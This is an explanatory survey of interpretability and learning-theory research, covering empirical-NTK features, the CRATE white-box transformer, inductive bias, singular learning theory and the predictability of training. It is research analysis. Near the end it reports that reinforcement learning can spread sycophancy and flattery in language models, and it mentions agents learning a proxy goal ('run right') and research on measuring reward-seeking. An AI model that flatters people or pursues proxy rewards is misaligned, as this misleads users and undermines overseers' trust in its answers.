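Jennifer Lin's *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) calculates the same products of gradients using the trained network's weights and looks for features among the kernel's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns a number to every example in a data set, so it can act as a feature. For instance, the number might be high for passages where a verb comes next and low for the rest. Lin explains in her post *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* that the objection about fixed features doesn't apply here, because this kernel can differ from the one at the start of training.

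She first tested the method on cases where the right answers were known. One test used small networks that represent many features with few units. When she listed the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, they dropped sharply at two places. One drop came at the number of features the network could reconstruct, and the other at the total number of features in the data.

Another test used a simple network with 512 hidden units that adds modulo 29. Its eigenvalues fall into two leading blocks of 56. The first block lines up with waves in the two input numbers, and the second with waves in their sum and difference. A perfect match would score 28. The first block scored 27.5 for waves in one input, the second scored 26.5 for waves in the sum, and random directions scored about 1.8.

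The first block existed before training. Lin explains that the network receives each number as a list containing a single 1, so the first layer's part of the kernel is zero for two sums unless they share a number. That pattern is much the same for every number, and waves are the natural eigenvectors of such a pattern. Part of the match therefore reflects how people chose to represent the inputs. The second block matched the sum waves only weakly at first. The match grew during training, fastest at about the time the network began to get new sums right.

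Lin's small transformer gives clearer evidence that the kernel can reveal learned content. Like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, it uses only a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed. In the run she reports in detail, they were 1 and 12. She calculated a separate kernel for the weights in each of several parts of the network, and the kernels' leading directions matched waves at these two frequencies with scores of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4. The infinite-width kernel is the same for every seed, so it could not have shown which frequencies this run used.

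The last test was on Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google. Lin took 1,024 passages from a collection of simple stories and used grammar software to label the word that the model predicted next, for example as a noun or a past-tense verb. She then calculated the 25 leading kernel directions at each of the model's 18 layers. For every label, she chose the best direction on half of the passages and tested it on the other half. For comparison, she did the same with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which a model's activations vary most. The score is the chance that a passage with the label ranks above one without it, so guessing would get 0.5:

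| Label of the predicted word | Kernel direction | Principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel directions did better than a simple alternative on 13 of the 14 labels, all except third person, though the advantage was modest. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) reports a comparable effect in a model of materials, where the trained kernel groups many related materials that differ in composition.

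These results are the best evidence so far that a kernel can show what a network has learned, and they depend on calculating the kernel from trained weights. The feature names came from earlier work on modular addition and from the grammar software, not from the kernel. Lin also notes that her evidence is correlational. Unlike Nanda and colleagues, she has not shown that intervening on the directions she found changes what a model does.

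## What does an architecture derived from a stated objective reveal?

A kernel machine is a new description of a network that somebody has already designed. Some researchers instead start with a formula that scores how good a representation of the input is, and then build a network whose layers should each improve the score a little. They therefore know what every layer is for before training begins. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) built a transformer this way in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*. They call it a white box because people understand "the motivation and structure of each network layer", whereas other writers use the term for full access to a system's internals.

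### One layer for each step

The simplest case is sparse coding, which describes a signal x as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary, much as a chord combines a few notes. A matrix D holds the dictionary, with one entry in each column. A list z records how much of each entry to use, with no negative amounts. A good z makes this quantity small:

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is half the squared error between the signal and its description. The second is a charge for every unit of every entry, with λ as the price. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, lowers the total by repeating one step:

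z ← max(0, z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) − ηλ)

Here x − Dz is the remaining error and η is the step size. Multiplying the error by Dᵀ (D with its rows and columns exchanged) shows how much each entry would help to reduce it. After the correction, the algorithm subtracts a little from every amount and sets any negative result to zero.

Suppose the dictionary entries are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the signal is (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the second entry. With λ = 0.2 and η = 0.5, the algorithm gives:

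| Step | z | Quantity to lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 2.000 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.90) | 0.680 |
| 2 | (0.48, 1.20) | 0.541 |
| 3 | (0.38, 1.36) | 0.480 |
| 10 | (0, 1.77) | 0.381 |

The algorithm uses both entries at first, but by step 10 it has dropped the unnecessary one. The best possible answer is (0, 1.8), which scores 0.380.

Each step multiplies by matrices, adds constants and replaces negative totals with zero, as a layer of an ordinary network does. Ten steps written out in sequence therefore make a ten-layer network. Researchers call this unrolled optimization, which *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) defines as building each layer from one step of an iterative algorithm. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun unrolled ISTA in 2010 and let training adjust the numbers in the layers.

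If training chooses the dictionary, people still know that the layers compute steps toward a sparse code, but not whether an entry stands for a pen stroke or a musical note. The quantity in the table is guaranteed to fall at every step because all the steps use the same D and η is small enough. If training gives each layer its own dictionary, that guarantee is lost, because there is no longer one fixed quantity that every layer lowers.

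### The objective behind CRATE

Yu and colleagues' network is called CRATE, short for coding-rate transformer. Like other transformers, it works on tokens, which are patches of an image or pieces of text. A table Z holds the network's current representation, with a column of d numbers for each of the N tokens. The network's layers should make this score, the sparse rate reduction, as large as possible on average over the data:

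R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

R(Z) estimates how many bits it would take to record all the tokens to within an error of ε, if they came from a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution:

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) ZᵀZ)

ZᵀZ is the table of dot products between tokens, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant, det, grows as the tokens spread out in more directions, so a large R means a varied representation.

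Rᶜ estimates the cost of recording the same tokens with the help of K subspaces. A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane, with p dimensions. The matrix Uₖ holds the directions that define subspace k, and UₖᵀZ gives the tokens' positions within it. Adding up the cost in every subspace gives

Rᶜ(Z; U) = Σₖ ½ log det(I + (p/Nε²) (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))

A small Rᶜ means the tokens fit the subspaces well. ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in Z, and λ sets how much they count against the score.

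A case with two tokens of two numbers each shows how the terms work together. Let the subspaces be the horizontal and vertical lines, set ε to 1 and use logarithms to base 2:

| Tokens | R | Rᶜ | R − Rᶜ | Non-zero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at (3, 0) | 2.12 | 1.66 | 0.46 | 2 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 3.32 | 2.46 | 0.86 | 2 |
| Both at (2.12, 2.12) | 2.12 | 2.46 | −0.34 | 4 |

The second row scores best because its tokens differ and each lies on one of the lines. The tokens in the third row are as similar to each other as those in the first, but they lie on neither line.

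Turning the tokens and the lines together by 45 degrees would change neither R nor Rᶜ, just as turning both of the courier's arrows left every fee unchanged. But it would increase the number of non-zero entries in the second row from two to four. The sparsity term therefore favours some coordinates over others. This removes much of the freedom that makes individual coefficients hard to interpret in a linear model, but it doesn't determine what the favoured coordinates refer to.

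### From the objective to the layers

Improving the whole score at once is expensive, so Yu and colleagues split each layer into two steps. The first compresses the tokens by lowering Rᶜ. Write Sₖ for the table of dot products between tokens within subspace k, and β for p/Nε². The gradient of Rᶜ is then

β Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ (I + βSₖ)⁻¹

Calculating the inverse for every subspace takes too long in a large network. Yu and colleagues replace it with I − βSₖ, which resembles replacing 1/(1 + a) with 1 − a. That works well when a is 0.1 (0.909 against 0.9) and badly when a is 2 (0.333 against −1). They then apply softmax to Sₖ, a function that turns each token's similarities into positive shares adding up to 1, so that each token draws mainly on tokens like itself. Apart from scale factors, the finished step is

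Y = Z + Σₖ Uₖ(UₖᵀZ) softmax(Sₖ)

This is very close to the attention step in an ordinary transformer, with one attention head for each subspace. The main difference is that an ordinary head uses three separate matrices to determine which tokens to compare and what to pass between them, while a CRATE head uses Uₖ for all three.

The second step makes the compressed tokens Y sparse. Yu and colleagues assume that the columns of a dictionary D are nearly at right angles to one another. Rewriting the tokens in terms of D then hardly changes R, so the step can concentrate on reducing the number of non-zero entries. It is a single step of ISTA that uses Y both as the signal and as the starting point:

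next Z = max(0, Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ)

It takes the place of the multi-layer perceptron, the part of an ordinary transformer that processes each token separately.

Yu and colleagues describe their choices as arguably the simplest possible, and say that a designer could replace any part with another that has the same role. In the version they tested, they replaced the outer Uₖ matrices in the attention step with a separately trained matrix W. The objective doesn't justify this change, which they made because it sped up training a lot.

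### What training still has to supply

The derivation gives people the operations, but not the numbers that go into them:

| Part of CRATE | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| Compress, then sparsify, in every layer | Yu and colleagues' derivation |
| Number and size of the layers and subspaces | Programmers |
| The directions in each Uₖ, separately for each layer | Training |
| The dictionary D, separately for each layer | Training |
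| The output matrix W | Training |
| The final classifier, which turns the representation into scores for each label | Training |

The training doesn't use the sparse rate reduction either. Yu and colleagues used the ordinary classification loss for images, and losses for predicting missing or next tokens for text. They describe this as separating "optimization" in the forward pass from "learning" in the backward pass. Gradient descent lowers the task loss, and the hope is that the subspaces and dictionaries it finds also suit the sparse rate reduction, from which the layers were derived.

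Rᶜ depends on the subspaces, which are learned in training, so the score can't be computed from the formula alone. In the example above, two tokens at (2.12, 2.12) score −0.34 when the subspaces are the horizontal and vertical lines. If the learned subspaces were the two diagonals instead, the same tokens would lie on one of them and R − Rᶜ would be 0.46. Someone who knows only the formula can't tell which tokens a particular CRATE model should leave in place and which it should move.

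Researchers can still work out some things without seeing the weights. In every head, the similarity between two tokens before softmax is the same in both directions, which isn't generally true of an ordinary transformer. No layer's output contains negative numbers. Researchers also know which matrix to inspect for subspaces and which for dictionary entries, so they have a better starting point than Jonas and Kording gave themselves with the microprocessor.

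### Do the layers lower what they should?

Yu and colleagues tested this on a trained model, averaging the results over 1,000 images. Both Rᶜ and the share of non-zero entries fell from one layer to the next in most cases. The share rose in the last layer, which they attribute to the classifier that follows it. The layers were much less effective in networks with little or no training. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) repeats the finding, stating that each layer consistently lowers both measures.

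These curves are weaker evidence than they look, because Yu and colleagues compared each layer's tokens with that layer's own subspaces. A fall between two layers could come from the change of subspaces as well as from compression. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, used the same subspaces before and after each step. They passed 196 random tokens through 12 attention layers with random subspaces and no sparsifying steps. Rᶜ, which the attention step is supposed to lower by compressing the tokens, rose at every layer.

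They traced this to the approximation. Take one token with a single coordinate, z = 0.5, and let Rᶜ = ½ log(1 + z²), using natural logarithms. The true gradient is z/(1 + z²) = 0.4, so a descent step of size 1 lowers z to 0.1. The approximate gradient, z − z³, is 0.375, so the same step lowers z to 0.125. But CRATE's attention step drops the z term and keeps a version of the −z³ term. With −z³ alone, the step raises z to 0.625.

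Hu and colleagues then trained four versions of the network on two sets of CIFAR photographs:

| Version | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention step as derived | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| The same with a minus sign, so that it compresses | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| As derived, but with the output matrix transposed | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| CRATE, with its separately trained output matrix | 86.67% | 62.40% |

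Correcting the sign helped a great deal, but the two most accurate versions kept the wrong sign and also departed from the derivation in another way. So CRATE's success can't be explained simply by its attention step doing what its designers intended.

Complete layers behaved better than the attention step alone. Before training, the full measure (the score with its sign reversed, so lower is better) fell almost steadily over the first 9 of 12 layers and then rose. Hu and colleagues suspect that the sparsifying step also does some compression. During training, the measure rose at every layer in all four versions, with a rare exception in the last layers of the version that follows the derivation. Hu and colleagues suggest that untrained layers compress too much and discard useful information, which training then restores.

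That seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that training made the layers more effective. But the two teams used different data, and Yu and colleagues plotted Rᶜ and sparsity separately, without R. Training can also raise a measure at every layer even if the measure still falls from one layer to the next. Both sets of curves may therefore be right, but Hu and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient descent moves toward weights that optimize the stated objective.

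The objective may still be useful for predicting which models will do well on new images. Hu and colleagues trained 64 models to the same training loss and tested how well each of 23 measures ranked them by the gap between their training and validation losses. For the narrower of two model widths, the sparse rate reduction measure did best, with a rank correlation of 0.445, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding it to the training loss raised CRATE's accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points on each data set. Hu and colleagues also warn that the measure isn't properly defined for standard transformers, which don't share one matrix between the three roles in attention.

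More recent work tries to close the gap between the two objectives. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) proposes a way to train such a network without labels while keeping its architecture consistent with its training objective. It uses LeJEPA, a method that pushes representations to spread evenly in all directions, much as the R term does. Closer agreement between the objectives would make it more reasonable to expect trained layers to do their stated job, but the subspaces would still depend on the data.

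### What it took to raise the accuracy

If CRATE worked as well as ordinary transformers, that would be some evidence that its objective captures what they do. On ImageNet, Yu and colleagues compared it with the vision transformer, or ViT:

| Model | Weights (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7% |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | 69.2% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3% |
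| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4% |

The claim that CRATE and ViT get similar results with similar numbers of weights is fair for CRATE-Base and ViT-Small. But CRATE-Large is slightly less accurate than ViT-Tiny, despite having more than 13 times as many weights.

The gap is wider for text. A CRATE model with 60 million weights had a loss of 3.37 on web text, against 3.04 for a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 64 million. These losses are equivalent to choosing, on average, between about 29 and 21 equally likely tokens respectively. Yu and colleagues also derived a decoder that reverses the layers. The combined network had less than a third of the weights of a standard one and, with 75 per cent of each image hidden, reconstructed images somewhat less accurately (a loss of 0.303 against 0.267).

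*Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, by Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), improved the image results by changing the sparsifying step. They started from a CRATE model with 68.5 per cent accuracy. A dictionary with four times as many entries added 5.3 points. Using a separate dictionary to convert the sparse code back into a token added 2.0, and summing the result with the original token instead of replacing that token added 0.7. Their largest model trained on labelled images, which used smaller image patches, reached 85.1 per cent.

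Ordinary transformers did better in like-for-like comparisons. One of Yang and colleagues' models scored 81.2 per cent, and they quote 84.0 per cent for a ViT of the same size class and patch size. In a test of still larger models on categories described only in words, their model scored 72.3 per cent and the ViT scored 79.1. Their text model had 120 million weights and a loss of 3.14 after 55 per cent of its planned training, compared with 2.85 for GPT-2 with 124 million weights.

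Yang and colleagues say that their changes preserve the mathematical interpretability of the network. The longer dictionary, which brought the largest gain, fits the theory of sparse coding. The other two changes fit it less closely. The network no longer passes the sparse code to the next layer. It also doesn't rebuild the token from the code, because the second dictionary differs from the first. The new step does nearly the same thing as an ordinary multi-layer perceptron. It multiplies its input by a wide matrix, sets negative values to zero, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the input.

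Other researchers have derived different layers from related objectives. The LeJEPA paper describes the Token Statistics Transformer, whose attention step takes time and memory proportional to the number of tokens. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* builds a network from attention alone, and *PRISM* (2026) derives a transformer that separates signal from noise. Since one family of objectives leads to several architectures, the success of one is limited evidence that the objective explains transformers in general.

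### Legs, faces and ears

Yu and colleagues also looked at what trained CRATE models had learned. In models trained only to classify images, maps of the attention between tokens often picked out the main object, although nobody had labelled any outlines. They measured this by using the tokens to mark out objects in 5,000 photographs, with average precision as the score (100 would be perfect):

| Training | CRATE-Base | ViT-Base |
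|---|---|---|
| With image labels | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Without labels, by a method called DINO | 1.0 | 1.8 |

When trained with labels, CRATE scores higher than the ordinary transformer, though both scores are very low. Yang and colleagues' large model raised the score to 1.4. But an ordinary transformer trained with DINO scores higher than all of them, so for this property the training method can matter more than how the architecture was derived.

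One attention head seemed to respond to animals' legs, and others to bodies, faces and ears. Yu and colleagues found these heads by running an image, such as a photograph of a horse, through the network, choosing four heads that looked meaningful, and checking them on other images. They knew from the derivation that each head would have a subspace, but they learned that one of the subspaces was about legs by looking at pictures, as they would have with any other network. They report no test of how removing the leg head affects the network's answers.

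### If the model optimizes a known quantity

In his post *Striking Implications for Learning Theory, Interpretability — and Safety?*, Roger Dearnaley took the paper to claim a proof that training produces models which themselves optimize the sparse rate reduction. If that were right, he argued, people could reason mathematically about a trained model's behaviour, and possibly its safety, from a description of what it optimizes. He also hoped that sparse features in nearly separate subspaces would be easier to interpret, and he suspected that ordinary transformers were approximating the same process. He said he wasn't expert enough to assess the paper fully and asked others to do so.

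The commenters were interested but cautious, and nobody in the discussion checked the derivation. One saw the published code and competitive image results as signs of quality, but on a quick look found few concrete measurements of interpretability. Someone replied by pointing to the segmentation results and the heads for parts of animals, and noted that the largest text models were only about the size of BERT and GPT-2. Another commenter, who had worked on reading information from models' internal states, said current methods were about 80 per cent accurate, which wasn't good enough, and thought a built-in sparse representation was promising.

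Dearnaley himself raised the difficulty that language models seem to have many more features than dimensions, so the features can't all be at right angles to one another. He thought the word "approximately" might resolve this, because a space with about a thousand dimensions has room for billions of directions that are nearly at right angles.

The larger problem is that Dearnaley's argument needs gradient descent to end at weights that optimize the sparse rate reduction, and Yu and colleagues don't prove that it does. They derive an architecture using several approximations and then train it on another loss, and Hu and colleagues' measurements suggest that this training often moves away from those weights. Dearnaley calls the trained model a mesa-optimizer, the usual term for a model that has learned to search for outputs that score well on some objective. But people wrote CRATE's optimization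 steps, and training doesn't change them, so they belong to its algorithmic form.

Even if every layer lowered the stated measure perfectly, a CRATE model trained on photographs of dogs and one trained on scans of tumours would encode different information. They would share all their equations and the formula for their objective, but each would have its own subspaces.

Two models can behave differently even if all their layers before the final classifier are identical. The classifier has one row of weights for each label. If someone swaps the rows for "cat" and "dog", every earlier layer produces the same tokens and the sparse rate reduction is unchanged, but the model now labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats. Training on the same photographs with the two labels swapped could produce such a model. Nobody could distinguish the two models using only the sparse rate reduction, even though they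 differ in most of what a user cares about.

The same is true of text. Yu and colleagues gave their CRATE model the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It assigned a probability of 28.0 per cent to "Mary" as the next word and 29.8 per cent to "the", whereas GPT-2 assigned 59.1 per cent to "Mary". One has to run a CRATE model or study its weights to find out how strongly it connects the drink with Mary.

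Knowing a network's design doesn't reveal what its weights encode, even if people build the network without gradient descent. Dearnaley mentions ReduNet, an earlier white-box design for images. People could build a moderately good version from one example of each class, without training. The examples would still determine the weights, so different examples would give a network that recognises different things.

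Mathematical results about the objective are possible, but they are narrower than the ones Dearnaley hoped for. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) studies a version of the coding objective that uses labels, and examines whether the relationship between representations and labels stays stable when the data change. It sets out what the objective guarantees and where the guarantees stop, but its results don't cover the architectures derived from the objective.

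Dearnaley's hope for easier interpretation is more plausible, because it doesn't depend on proving anything about behaviour from the objective alone. Researchers would use the derivation to decide where to look, then find out what each subspace or dictionary entry represents. One commenter estimated that a good test would need a language model with at least 7 billion weights, and noted that training one would be expensive. The largest text model in Yang and colleagues' study had 120 million weights.

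## How much of what a model learns can be predicted from how it was trained?

Running the same training code on the same data, with the same random seed and hardware, should produce the same weights. But finding out what those weights are requires running the code, and someone still has to work out what they encode. It would be more useful to predict what sort of thing a model will learn before training it. Knowing CRATE's architecture and objective wasn't enough to predict that one of its heads would respond to legs, because the head learned this from the training photographs. People who also know the data and the learning rule can predict more.

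### Two rules for one game

Training data doesn't always determine which rule a model learns, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. In one well-known experiment, an agent was trained to fetch a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The rules "go to the coin" and "run right" therefore earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent learned to run right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions both this experiment and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease.

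When two rules fit the training data equally well, the training recipe's inductive bias determines which one the model learns. Running right seems easier to learn than going to the coin, since an agent can do it without recognising coins. But if programmers gave the agent the coin's coordinates as an input, both rules might be equally easy to learn.

Someone who knows how the agent was trained can therefore predict with some confidence that it will reach the right-hand end of levels like those in training. To predict what it will do when the coin is elsewhere, they would need to know the bias or test the agent. Programmers could break the tie between "collect the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" by moving the coin in some training levels, but other ties would remain, such as the one between "collect the coin" and "collect anything yellow".

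Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that many settings of a large network's weights can have equally low loss but solve the task in qualitatively different ways. They hold that such networks behave differently on new inputs because their internal algorithms differ, so good scores on familiar data are not enough to show which algorithm a network learned.

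### The clock and the pizza

Differences between the algorithms two networks have learned are not always obvious, even on a task as small as modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues called the rotation method, which multiplies cosines and sines to add two angles, the "clock". The paper reported that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could lead it to learn a different method, the "pizza", from the same training sums.

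The pizza method starts by adding the two points on the circle, rather than their angles. For angles x and y, this gives

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) · cos((x + y)/2)

sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) · sin((x + y)/2)

The result points at half the total angle, so the network can still recover the answer from it. With a modulus of 5, the marks for 4 and 3 are at 288 and 216 degrees. Adding the two points gives (−0.5, −1.539), which lies at 252 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 504 degrees, which is 144 after subtracting a full turn, the mark for 2.

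The length of the result depends on how far apart the two numbers are. It is 1.618 for 4 and 3, but only 0.618 for 0 and 2, and on a larger circle it is close to zero for numbers on nearly opposite sides. For those pairs, the network gets almost no information from that frequency and has to rely on other frequencies. With the clock method, the strength of the signal doesn't depend on which numbers the network is adding.

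McCracken and colleagues replied in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the two methods are variants of one scheme, in which a network combines rough answers from several frequencies. It can be useful to describe them either as two methods or as one scheme, but the choice affects how much researchers can predict. Researchers can now expect a network to combine several frequencies if they know the task and that the training recipe is typical. They need more detail about the recipe to predict how the network will combine the two numbers at each frequency, and they have to inspect the trained network to learn which frequencies it uses. Anyone who claims that the recipe predicts what a network learns therefore has to say in how much detail.

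### Strong patterns first

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a science that links patterns in the data to structure inside the model, and that structure to behaviour on new inputs. Researchers already know that networks tend to learn stronger patterns earlier. Mathematicians can work this out exactly for a deep linear network, which has several layers but no activation function.

Take a two-layer network with one weight in each layer, so that its output is a·b·x. Let s be the strength of the pattern in the data, meaning the value of a·b that fits best. If the weights start equal and positive, the inputs have an average square of 1, and gradient descent on half the squared error takes infinitely small steps, then the product u = a·b changes at the rate

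du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow at first because u is small, then speeds up, and slows again as u approaches s. If u starts at u₀, it reaches half of s at time

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s

With u₀ = 0.001, the network has half-learned a pattern of strength 4 at time 1.04, and one of strength 1 at time 3.45. A similar calculation applies to each of the main patterns in a larger linear network's data, so researchers who have measured the patterns' strengths can predict from the training recipe which one the network will learn first, and roughly when.

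Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite evidence of a similar progression in small language models. The models first learn which token tends to follow another, then longer sequences, and later more complex structures such as matching nested brackets. But nobody has a list of all the patterns in a large collection of text, ranked by strength. A linear network can only learn patterns that a standard calculation on the data would also find, whereas a language model may learn procedures that no one has thought to look for.

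### A price on complexity

The coin example assumes that two rules fit equally well. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, also covers cases in which one solution fits slightly worse but is simpler. Most of its results concern Bayesian inference, which starts with a spread of possible weights and makes each setting more or less probable according to how well it explains n training examples. For the weights around a particular solution, the theory gives an approximate cost:

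cost = n·ℓ + λ·log n

Here ℓ is the average loss per example, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. The solution with the lower value of the formula is more probable.

Simple solutions have a low λ because the weights around them can vary a lot without raising the loss much. Suppose a model has one weight, w, whose best value is zero. If the extra loss is w², it stays below 0.0001 only while w is within 0.01 of zero. If the extra loss is w⁴, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, a range ten times as wide. As the permitted extra loss ε shrinks, the range of allowed weights shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, so λ is ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second.

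Imagine training a network to imitate a player who always fetches the coin, in levels where the coin is occasionally somewhere other than the right-hand end. "Go to the coin" now fits slightly better than "run right". Let the losses be 0.10 and 0.11, and suppose that the coin rule is more complex, with a λ of 20 against 5. These figures are invented, but they show how the formula works:

| Training examples | Cost of "run right" | Cost of "go to the coin" | More probable |
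|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 144.5 | 238.2 | Run right |
| 10,000 | 1,146.1 | 1,184.2 | Run right |
| 100,000 | 11,057.6 | 10,230.3 | Go to the coin |

Below about 14,400 examples, the simpler rule is more probable even though it fits the data worse. Above that number, the better-fitting rule is more probable, because the penalty for a worse fit grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of that number. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think this matters for developers who try to shape a model's behaviour through its training data. Even thousands of pages of specifications that single out one best behaviour may allow a much simpler shortcut that fits nearly as well.

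Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, and the solution it finds may not be the most probable one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers first approached a general solution with a low λ and later settled on a memorising solution with a higher one, the order that the formula suggests. The addition network instead memorised its sums before it developed a general method. So people can't assume that a training recipe will produce the simpler solution first without knowing more about how training will proceed.

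Researchers also can use the formula to compare only solutions they have already found, because they estimate a solution's complexity, λ, from a particular setting of the weights and the data. They may be able to explain why a network learns to run right rather than seek the coin, but they couldn't use the formula to discover that running right was an option.

### Can there be a mechanics of learning?

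Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about a broader theory. In most sciences, researchers have to infer the equations of motion from observations. Researchers studying neural networks know these equations from the start and can record every weight and gradient during training, so Simon and colleagues see the main obstacle as "not *opacity*, but *complexity*".

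They identify five kinds of work from which a theory is emerging:

| Kind of work | Example | What it helps people predict or explain |
|---|---|---|
| Settings with exact solutions | Deep linear networks | The course of training |
| Limiting cases | Infinitely wide networks | Whether features change during training |
| Empirical laws | Scaling laws | Loss on new data for a given size and amount of training |
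| Theories of training settings | Rules for adjusting settings as width grows | Which settings for a small model will suit a large one |
| Behaviour common to many systems | Similar representations in different models | Which regularities a theory has to explain |

Developers already use scaling laws to help decide how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data. But two language models can have the same loss while one is better at chemistry and the other at French, so we can't tell what a model knows from its predicted loss. Simon and colleagues accept this limit and want a theory of coarse averages, like theories in physics that don't follow every particle. They compare interpretability research to biology. They also concede that people still train networks largely by trial and error.

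Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl also start from the fact that researchers have full access to the learning process, but they are less hopeful. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* treats training as a complex system, like those that natural scientists study. The system's state is the current list of weights, the update rule determines the next state, and the training data are the environment.

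Stein and Raidl attribute the difficulty of understanding training to three properties. First, small differences in the starting weights can grow, much as a slight difference in position decides which side of a roof a ball on the ridge rolls down. Second, training involves feedback, since each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. Third, training is sensitive to the data. They say that removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some of the difficulty may be impossible to remove.

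That argument is strongest for the exact path of the weights, which isn't always what people want to predict. With s = 1, the weights in the two-weight network above both end at 1 if they start at 0.1, and both end at −1 if they start at −0.1. Their product is 1 either way, so the trained networks compute the same function. In the networks trained on the fly's wiring, however, groups with almost the same error differed in whether the neuron T4c prefers upward or downward movement. Different starting weights can therefore change what a network learns, change only how the weights express it, or do something in between, as with the addition network's frequencies.

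In some kinds of training, the path of the weights is also more predictable than these three properties might suggest. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores for its own outputs, most of the improvement in reasoning comes from a rank-1 part of the change in the weights. A rank-1 table is one in which every row is a multiple of a single row, so a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns can be described with 2,000 numbers instead of a million. This part follows a nearly straight path during training, and the paper predicts its later values from its early ones, which saves training steps. A researcher could make that forecast without knowing what the new weights represent.

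### The same reward, opposite effects

Reinforcement learning also makes prediction harder because, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note, the model's own actions help determine the data it learns from. Two models trained with the same reward can therefore change in opposite directions.

Suppose that two models answer arithmetic questions and sometimes add flattery. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. A training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and that of every wrong answer by 0.8:

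| Share of answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with flattery | 30% | 10% |
| Correct, without flattery | 20% | 40% |
| Wrong, with flattery | 10% | 30% |
| Wrong, without flattery | 40% | 20% |
| **All flattery before the step** | 40% | 40% |
| **All flattery after the step** | 44% | 36% |

Both models were right half the time and flattered 40 per cent of the time. Flattery became more common in A because A's correct answers happened to contain more of it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking, and show that it follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If a trait is a fixed property of the outputs, then

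change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

For each output, s is the amount of the trait and ω is the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is the average of ω·s minus the product of the averages of ω and s. For model A this is 0.44 − 1 × 0.40 = 0.04, the 4-point rise in the table.

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each, where they could calculate everything exactly. They kept the reward the same and varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good responses. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

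They then trained a language model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a hint from another person, which was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and tested how much changing the hint affected its answers. The sum of the covariances over 100 updates closely matched the measured change in sycophancy.

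This is good evidence that the equation, with covariances estimated from samples, accounts for how a trait spreads. But the equation doesn't forecast that spread from the training recipe, because ω requires the model's probabilities both before and after each update. Even a rough forecast would have to start from what the model already tends to do, as A and B show.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses the same problem with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models.

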